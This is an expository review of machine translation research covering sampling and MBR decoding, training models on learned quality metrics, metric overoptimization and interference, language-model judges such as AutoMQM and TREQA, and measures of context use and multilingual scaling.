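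The usual remedies cut off this tail imperfectly. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, however sure or unsure the model is. Nucleus sampling can keep hundreds of them, and in one case it needed almost 400 to reach a total of 0.9. Epsilon sampling, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2022, drops every token whose probability is below a threshold ε and draws from the rest in proportion to

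p(token)^(1/τ)

With ε = 0.02, at most 50 tokens can pass the cutoff. The temperature τ controls how evenly the method draws among them. If only two tokens pass, with probabilities of 0.64 and 0.16, they get 80 and 20 per cent of the draws at τ = 1, but about 67 and 33 per cent at τ = 2.

Freitag and colleagues generated 1,024 candidates per sentence and chose among them by MBR decoding with BLEURT, another metric trained on human ratings. Professional translators then marked the errors using MQM. In this study, MQM scores are penalties, so lower is better.

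| Method | English–German | English–Chinese | German–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.36 | 4.77 | 1.43 | 3.61 |
| Best MBR result without epsilon sampling | 1.13 | 3.97 | 1.22 | 3.12 |
| Epsilon sampling, τ = 1 | 1.04 | 3.61 | 1.07 | 3.02 |
| Epsilon sampling, τ = 2 | 1.26 | 4.40 | 1.25 | 3.38 |

Epsilon sampling at τ = 1 had 16 to 25 per cent fewer penalty points than beam search. It was significantly better than every other sampling method except one top-k setting in Chinese–English. In German–English it even beat the human translation, which scored 1.26 and contained many errors.

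The last row shows overoptimization again. Raising the temperature to 2 improved the BLEURT score in three of the four language pairs, but the translators found more errors in all four. With more varied candidates, MBR decoding was apparently more likely to choose translations that BLEURT overrates.

A few examples suggest why the threshold helps. In one, the German sentence says that a security service is monitoring a curfew. Top-k sampling led to a translation in which a guard "keeps watch over the area", and nucleus sampling led to one in which a guard watches "the premises". The model had given both "area" and "premises" a probability below 0.02, so epsilon sampling could not have produced either word.

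Freitag and colleagues admit that the method was far too slow for most uses. Comparing 1,024 candidates with each other takes about a million BLEURT runs per sentence.

### Metrics in training

Training a model on a metric takes more computation at the start but adds none to each translation. In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) compared metrics in three roles: filtering the training data, providing the reward in reinforcement learning, and ranking candidates.

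They started from T5-Large, a general pretrained model, and fine-tuned it on four datasets. Two were large WMT collections, with 4.5 million English–German and over 40 million English–French sentence pairs. The other two were smaller sets of talks in the same languages, with 215,000 and 242,000 pairs.

To filter the training data, Ramos and colleagues scored every sentence pair in the two large collections with COMET-QE and kept the highest-scoring 500,000 for German and 300,000 for French, sizes they had chosen on development data. Ordinary fine-tuning on these subsets beat fine-tuning on the full collections. BLEU rose from 35.0 to 35.5 in German and from 31.5 to 35.6 in French, and COMET rose by one to two points. Random subsets did not improve BLEU. In French, filtering by the similarity of MUSE sentence representations did nearly as well as COMET-QE, but the same approach with XLM-R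 lowered BLEU to 25.0.

The reinforcement learning used PPO, with BLEU, COMET or COMET-QE as the reward, and worked best with filtered data. For ranking, the model generated 100 candidates per sentence. The table gives BLEU, then COMET on a scale of 0 to 100. Results for the two WMT sets use filtered data.

| Method | WMT German | WMT French | Talks German | Talks French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 35.5 / 85.5 | 35.6 / 80.5 | 32.8 / 84.8 | 41.5 / 84.4 |
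| Reinforcement learning with COMET-QE | 36.0 / 86.7 | 36.3 / 82.4 | 34.5 / 85.3 | 44.6 / 85.3 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE | 31.5 / 87.1 | 30.0 / 82.8 | 32.3 / 86.4 | 42.5 / 86.6 |
| MBR decoding with COMET | 33.6 / 88.0 | 34.9 / 85.0 | 33.3 / 86.7 | 39.0 / 86.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, then MBR | 34.6 / 88.2 | 35.5 / 84.9 | 34.2 / 86.6 | 44.1 / 86.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised both BLEU and COMET on every dataset. Reranking and MBR decoding raised COMET further but usually lowered BLEU. Combining reinforcement learning with MBR decoding kept nearly all of the COMET gain and recovered some of the lost BLEU, making it the most attractive combination in the table.

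Ramos and colleagues' scores only weakly support their conclusions that reinforcement learning with filtering is clearly superior to reranking and that learned metrics make better rewards than BLEU. BLEURT, which was not used for training or ranking here, rose on all four datasets with MBR decoding but on none after reinforcement learning with COMET-QE. The choice of reward also made little difference. In WMT German, training on BLEU gave a COMET score of 86.8, against 86.7 for training on COMET. The main comparisons also had no human evaluation, which the 2022 results had shown to be necessary.

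The stronger argument for training is speed. On WMT German, reinforcement learning took a one-time 288 minutes, and the model then translated the 2,999 test sentences in 5 minutes. MBR decoding took 212 minutes for the same sentences. At those rates, training saves time overall after about 4,000 sentences.

Training on a metric can also go badly wrong. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly sampled eight translations of each sentence and trained the model on the one that a quality estimation metric scored highest. In one Chinese–English example, the metric gave a score of 2.84 to a correct translation about drinking Red Label whisky, but 5.60 to a version that added invented advice about drinking responsibly and 4.58 to a version in German.

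Once bad translations score well, the model learns to produce more of them. In the worst case, involving Ukrainian and Czech, average BLEURT fell from 59.4 to 41.4 while COMET rose from 71.2 to 73.6, even though COMET used the human references. When Fernandes and colleagues rejected any candidate in the wrong language or of an implausible length, BLEURT instead rose from 59.4 to 65.9. These rules catch crude failures but would miss a fluent mistranslation of normal length.

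Fernandes also worked on MT-Pref, a dataset for training translation models on preferences, which Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) describe in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*. They first asked linguists to score translations by five strong systems, then looked for the metric that best matched the scores. The best match was an average of two XCOMET models, though its top choice was also the linguist's only 47 per cent of the time in English–German and 49 per cent in Chinese–English. They used this metric to choose the best and worst of up to six translations per sentence, which gave 18,000 preference pairs in 18 language directions. These labels are presumably more reliable than the metric's top choices, because the best and worst translations are easier to tell apart than the best few. Training the 7-billion-parameter TowerInstruct model on MT-Pref with a method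 related to DPO raised its COMET score from 84.3 to 85.1 for translation out of English.

### Can another metric check the result?

The obvious precaution is to optimise one metric and evaluate with another. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They call it metric interference when a metric influences translations that are later scored by the same metric or a related one. This happens directly in MBR decoding and indirectly when a metric is used to filter training data.

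The problem was milder when metrics were used to filter training data. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million, using a different metric to select the pairs each time. Each metric tended to give higher scores to the model trained on the data it was used to select, but filtering beat random selection according to most metrics. This supports the filtering results of Ramos and colleagues, though it doesn't show which metric is best for filtering.

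MBR decoding distorted the scores much more. With English–Chinese translations from the 7-billion-parameter Tower-v2, MBR decoding with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4. A gain of that size normally means that people prefer the new system more than 90 per cent of the time. But BLEURT fell slightly, and chrF, which counts shared character sequences, fell from 43.2 to 39.8.

Switching to another learned metric does not solve the problem, because learned metrics have similar designs and training data. Pombal and colleagues found that MBR decoding with BLEURT also distorted COMET scores, though less than decoding with COMET did. The problem also appeared at the 2024 WMT contest, where Tower-v2, a system Fernandes had helped build, used MBR decoding with COMET. Automatic metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but human judges did not.

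Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MintAdjust, that learns to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that COMET did not influence. An evaluator then replaces the suspect system's COMET scores with the predicted ones. On the WMT data, the correction left accuracy at 0.828 for comparisons involving Tower-v2 and raised it from 0.678 to 0.685 among the strongest systems. A different choice of input metrics and training systems raised overall accuracy to 0.866, which still leaves a fair amount of error. Two popular alternatives, XCOMET and MetricX, were no more accurate than COMET. Close comparisons between good systems still require human evaluation.

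### How many candidates are enough?

Computation remains the other obstacle to reranking, and it matters more now that the method is common. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Quit While You're Ahead* that nearly all the top systems in recent WMT contests used reranking to choose translations or to build training data. Earlier work reduced the computation needed for the comparisons in MBR decoding, but with large language models, generating the candidates can take more computation than ranking them.

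Chen and colleagues therefore generate candidates eight at a time, up to 512, and stop early if the best score settles. In their main setting, this means it has varied by no more than 0.001 over eight batches. Across three models and 19 language pairs, stopping early made MBR decoding 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast and reranking 3.4 to 4.1 times as fast, with little change in most automatic scores.

Stopping early may also reduce overoptimization. In reranking on the 2024 WMT data, it lowered the score that the reranker was maximising, but raised a character-based score for all three models and an independent language model judge's score for two of them. These results are consistent with the idea that some later candidates were chosen only because the metric overrated them.

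Some sentences also need more candidates than others. In *When is more search useful?* (October 2026), Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins generated 1,024 candidates per sentence and measured how quality grew with the number used. With a 2-billion-parameter translation model, about 60 per cent of sentences reached at least 95 per cent of their possible quality gain by 128 candidates, while others kept improving.

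It is hard to tell the two groups apart in advance. For MBR decoding, the model's uncertainty about its first translation correlated well with how much a sentence could gain (0.69), but barely with how many candidates it needed (0.13). Once some candidates exist, how much they differ in meaning is a better sign. When Garcia Gilabert and colleagues expanded only some sentences from 8 to 256 candidates, choosing the sentences with the most varied candidates came closest to a perfect choice.

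They measured these gains with COMET, which also guided the MBR decoding. Rising COMET scores may therefore mean that the translations are improving, or that the search has more chances to find translations that COMET scores too highly.

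## Measuring translation errors, use of context, explanations and scale

A COMET score shows roughly how good a translation is but not which words are wrong. Professional translators can mark the errors with MQM, but their time is expensive. In *The Devil is in the Errors*, Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether a large language model could mark them instead, using a method called AutoMQM.

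### AutoMQM

The AutoMQM prompt asks a model to identify the major and minor errors in a translation. It defines major errors as real mistakes of translation or grammar, and minor ones as small imperfections or matters of taste. The model gets the source sentence, the translation, a few worked examples and sometimes a human reference. The examples list each error as the faulty words followed by a severity and a category. Without examples, the models' answers were uninformative or hard for a program to read.

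A program, not the model, calculates the score from the model's list of errors, using the same weights as human MQM. Most major errors get 5 penalty points, most minor ones get 1, minor punctuation errors get 0.1, and a translation too garbled to analyse gets 25. If the model lists "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error in "The worst food in the world are Portuguese", the translation gets 5 + 1 = 6 points.

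Fernandes and colleagues compared this with asking the model for a score from 0 to 100. They used two sizes of Google's PaLM-2 (Bison and the larger Unicorn) on translations from the 2022 WMT contest. All the methods below had access to a reference translation.

| Method | Pairs of systems ranked correctly (%) | Correlation, English–German | Correlation, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bison, direct score | 86.4 | 0.394 | 0.322 |
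| Bison, AutoMQM | 84.0 | 0.369 | 0.355 |
| Unicorn, direct score | 86.4 | 0.401 | 0.349 |
| Unicorn, AutoMQM | 87.6 | 0.432 | 0.442 |
| MetricX-XXL | 81.1 | 0.549 | 0.581 |

The first column shows how often a method ranked two translation systems in the same order as the human MQM scores did. The correlations are for individual translations.

Listing errors helped Unicorn, especially in Chinese–English, but made little difference to Bison, so the method seems to need a large model. Accuracy in ranking systems rose only from 86.4 to 87.6 per cent, or two more correct pairs out of 169. On individual translations, Unicorn remained well behind MetricX-XXL, a metric trained on human ratings. Fine-tuning Bison on such ratings closed most of this gap in English–German, but the fine-tuned model gives only a score.

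The comparison also slightly favours AutoMQM. Fernandes and colleagues reported its results for the best sets of examples they had tried, apparently picked on the same test data, whereas direct scoring used no examples. Examples almost never improved direct scoring anyway, though. After seeing a single example with a score of 79, the model gave 79 more often than any other score, although it had never given it before. AutoMQM improved with up to four examples and then levelled off, and the choice of examples mattered less.

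AutoMQM found over half of the words in errors that annotators had marked as major. COMET-WL, a model trained to label individual words as good or bad, found 25 per cent of them in English–German and 18 per cent in Chinese–English. But AutoMQM flagged far too much. The errors Unicorn marked averaged about five words, compared with about two for the annotators, and most of the words it flagged were not in any error the annotators had marked.

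The need for annotated examples also limited the tests to these two language pairs. For Kazakh and Gujarati, Fernandes and colleagues could test only direct scoring, which did worse than a trained metric that had seen no ratings for those languages either.

### TREQA

Errors in a novel may only show up over several sentences, and metrics trained on single sentences can miss them. In *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?*, Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) instead gave translations a reading comprehension test. Their method, TREQA (Translation Evaluation via Question Answering), has three steps:

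1. A language model writes questions and short answers in English about the source passage, the reference or both. It can also look at the competing translations, so that it asks about points where they differ.
2. A language model answers each question from the translation, and again from the source or reference.
3. LERC, a model trained on human ratings of answers, scores how well the two answers agree, from 1 to 5. The average over all questions is the translation's score.

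Whether an error is detected depends heavily on the questions. "Which country's food is this about?" has the same answer in "The worst food in the world are Portuguese" and in the correct translation, so it doesn't reveal the error, but "How good is Portuguese food?" does. A model given both translations should be more likely to generate the second question.

Fernandes and colleagues first tested TREQA on 180 literary passages translated into English from six languages. For each passage, an expert had chosen the better of two translations. The best version of TREQA, which used GPT-4o and was given both translations and a reference, agreed with the expert 65.0 per cent of the time, against 62.2 per cent for COMET. The difference is five passages and could easily be chance, especially as this was the best of six versions with a reference.

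Here, showing the translations to the question writer raised GPT-4o's score from 59.4 to 65.0 per cent but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 63.3 to 58.3 per cent.

The second dataset paired Google Translate's versions of passages from novels with human translations, and the methods were given no reference translation. Showing the translations to the question writer now helped in all nine comparisons, but TREQA still did worse than GEMBA-MQM, a simpler prompt that asks for MQM errors much as AutoMQM does. GEMBA-MQM gave the best results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

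| Agreement with experts (%) | German–English | French–English | Russian–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-QE | 37.3 | 33.3 | 51.3 |
| Best TREQA result | 52.0 | 47.3 | 58.7 |
| GEMBA-MQM with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.0 | 54.0 | 61.3 |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. COMET-QE scored 33.3 per cent in French, so far below this that it must have consistently favoured the translations experts liked less. In French, even the best judge was only slightly better than guessing.

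An early design of TREQA also had a position bias. It treated the answers from the model that wrote the questions as the correct ones. Accuracy rose sharply when the better translation came first in the prompt, and fell below chance when the worse one did. The model had been copying answers from whichever translation came first, despite instructions to take them from the original. TREQA therefore answers the questions again from the source or reference, which reduces the bias.

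The method is also unstable. Even with random sampling switched off, small differences in low-level GPU operations could change the questions. When Fernandes and colleagues used sampling, one run reached nearly 70 per cent on the literary passages. Showing the translations to a large model made its results steadier, presumably because it had fewer sensible questions to choose from.

Some failures were easier to understand, such as when a question repeated a translator's mistake or missed the differences between the translations, or when the answering model gave an answer that the passage didn't support. A user can at least read the questions and see what went wrong, which isn't possible with a COMET score.

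### How good are language-model judges now?

Language-model judges have improved a lot since these experiments. In *Beyond Prompts* (October 2026), Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues collected expert error marks for 600 English–Russian translations. Three professional linguists from a pool of 35 marked each translation independently. For each translation, Popov and colleagues held out one expert's marks and measured how well they agreed with the other two experts' marks, then tested language models the same way.

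The table gives F1, which combines the share of the errors a judge marks that match an expert's with the share of the expert's errors that the judge finds. The last column shows how often the judge agreed with the experts' MQM scores about which of two translations was better.

| Judge | Error-span F1 | Better translation chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out expert | 45.5 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.4, GEMBA-MQM prompt | 31.3 | 58.7 |
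| GPT-5.4, new prompt | 48.7 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, new prompt | 47.9 | 74.7 |
| Three models combined | 52.1 | 69.3 |

The combination uses Claude Opus 4.6 to merge its own error list with those from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It beat the held-out expert mainly by finding more of the errors. But most of the improvement over the 2023 prompt came from giving GPT-5.4 a better prompt, before any merging. Popov and colleagues didn't rerun AutoMQM, which they describe as a short prompt of the same kind as GEMBA-MQM.

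The new prompt has different instructions and two new examples. With GPT-5.2, the new instructions alone scored 34.2 and the old prompt with the new examples scored 34.7, but the two changes together scored 45.7. Several linguists annotated the new examples and settled their disagreements. Examples with noisier annotations, from a WMT contest, gave worse results than no examples. The number of examples mattered much less, which fits AutoMQM's results, which levelled off early as examples were added.

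An F1 above the experts' means that the models agree with individual experts more than the experts agree with each other, not that the models are more accurate. The experts don't agree very much. The test also counts two errors as matching if they overlap by a single character, which is lenient towards judges that mark long stretches of text. The held-out expert was still better at choosing between translations according to MQM, although Gemini came very close. When the experts scored accuracy and fluency separately, the combined models matched the held-out expert.

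Results in other languages were less even. Popov and colleagues compared the combined models with a second human annotator in five more language pairs. The models had a higher F1 in English–German, Chinese–English and Czech–German, but a lower F1 in English–Italian and English–Chinese. In those last two pairs, about nine in ten errors the models listed matched nothing in the human annotations. Some of these may have been real errors, since the annotators had marked few errors. The study did not cover languages with little data.

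The clearest advantage of model judges is their lower cost. For 10,000 translations, Popov and colleagues estimate that one pass by an expert would cost about $48,900, compared with $1,720 for the combined models and between $20 and $385 for a single model. The lower cost also makes it practical to use a model judge in training, with the usual risk of overoptimization.

### Does a translation model use context?

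An English sentence may be impossible to translate correctly on its own. In "The Church is merciful. It always welcomes the misguided lamb", the German for "it" should be *sie* because *Kirche* (church) is feminine, but the second sentence contains no clue to this. Developers can give a model the previous sentences, but it may not use them.

To measure this, Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, proposed conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI). It is the average gain in the log-probability of a correct translation when the model can see the context:

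CXMI ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ log [q(yᵢ | xᵢ, Cᵢ) / q(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is a source sentence, yᵢ its human translation, Cᵢ the context and N the number of sentences. If the previous sentence raises the probability of *sie* from 0.2 to 0.6, that word contributes log 3, or about 1.1. A word whose probability stays the same contributes nothing, and context that misleads the model gives a negative value. Fernandes and colleagues trained one model with varying amounts of context and used it for both probabilities, so that differences between two models wouldn't distort the result.

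They tested English–German and English–French models on talks. Most of the gain came from the first sentence of context, and further sentences added little. Models used target context (the translations of previous sentences) more than source context. A stronger, pretrained English–German model barely used source context.

CXMI also partly agreed with an older test of whether a model prefers the right pronoun to a wrong one. The correlation was about 0.37 in German, so the two measures are far from interchangeable. *Context-aware Neural Machine Translation for English-Japanese Business Scene Dialogues* (2023) later applied CXMI to other kinds of context, such as information about the speaker and the scene.

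To make models use context more, Fernandes and colleagues introduced context-aware word dropout, which replaces random words in the current source sentence with a placeholder during training and leaves the context intact. This pushes the model to get the missing information from the context. In the example about the church, an ordinary context-aware model produced *es*, while one trained with this method produced *sie*.

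CXMI rose as they dropped more words. For a model with one previous sentence on each side, dropping 10 per cent of words raised accuracy on the German pronoun test from 61.1 to 66.0 per cent. BLEU rose from 26.9 to 27.7, but dropout raised it by about as much in a model with no context. Most of the BLEU gain therefore probably has nothing to do with context, and the pronoun test is better evidence for the method. Pretrained models gained little, and their accuracy on the same test stayed at about 80 per cent.

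#### The MuDA benchmark

Pronouns are only one case where context matters. In *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021), which appeared in its final form in 2023, Fernandes and co-authors looked for others by calculating the gain for each word separately. They examined the words that gained most from context in translations from English into 14 languages and found five recurring phenomena:

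- **Word choice:** a document should usually translate the same term in the same way throughout.
- **Formality:** French, for instance, has two words for "you".
- **Pronouns:** these may depend on the grammatical gender of an earlier noun.
- **Verb form:** Spanish has several past forms where English has one.
- **Ellipsis:** "I don't" may need a verb from the previous sentence.

They then wrote programs to tag such words in any set of translated documents. The resulting benchmark, MuDA (Multilingual Discourse-Aware), checks whether a system's translation of the tagged words matches the reference. In a manual check of eight languages, nearly all the tags were right except those for ellipsis, where precision ranged from 26 to 78 per cent.

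Context-aware models gained little on MuDA. Small ones often handled formality and ellipsis better than models without context, but not word choice or verb form, and their COMET scores were lower. Larger pretrained models did somewhat better with context, especially when they were given human translations of the previous sentences, whereas a system in real use has only its own translations, which may contain errors.

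Among commercial systems, DeepL beat Google Translate on most measures and did better with whole documents than with one sentence at a time. These were the versions available in April 2021. *When Does Translation Require Context?* warns that the results may not apply to translators built on large language models, which train on much longer texts. MuDA can also mark down a good translation for using a synonym.

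### Explanations that teach

CXMI measures how much a model uses its context, but it's often useful to know which words in an input led to a decision. Many methods highlight the supposedly important words, but they often disagree. In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) judged explanations by whether they help a student model predict what the original model, the teacher, will do.

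The student learns to match a small set of the teacher's decisions and the explanations for them. The method then tests the student on new examples without explanations, calculates how a small change to the explainer would have changed the student's errors, and adjusts the explainer to reduce them. This process repeats while the teacher stays the same. The explainer is simple. It learns how much weight to give each of the teacher's attention heads, the components that determine how much the model draws on each word.

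In one experiment, the teacher classified film reviews as positive or negative. With 500 training examples, students with learned explanations matched the teacher's decisions 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 81.7 per cent for students without explanations. The students were neural networks, however, and explanations that help a network learn might not help a person.

### Scaling with several languages

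Developers of multilingual models also have to decide how much training data to use for each language. Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained over 200 models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, mostly on two language pairs at a time. The test loss for language pair i followed

Lᵢ(N; p) = β_{p,i} · N^(−αᵢ) + L∞,ᵢ

where N is the number of parameters, p the pair's share of the training data and L∞,ᵢ the loss that would remain however large the model became. Changing p altered only β. If German gets a smaller share, its loss is higher at every model size, but doubling the model still divides the part above L∞ by the same factor, 2^α.

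Translation from English into German was no better when German shared a model with French than with Chinese, although German is more closely related to French. Translation into English benefited much more from sharing. Every language pair had at least 600 million training sentences, so the law may not hold for languages with little data.
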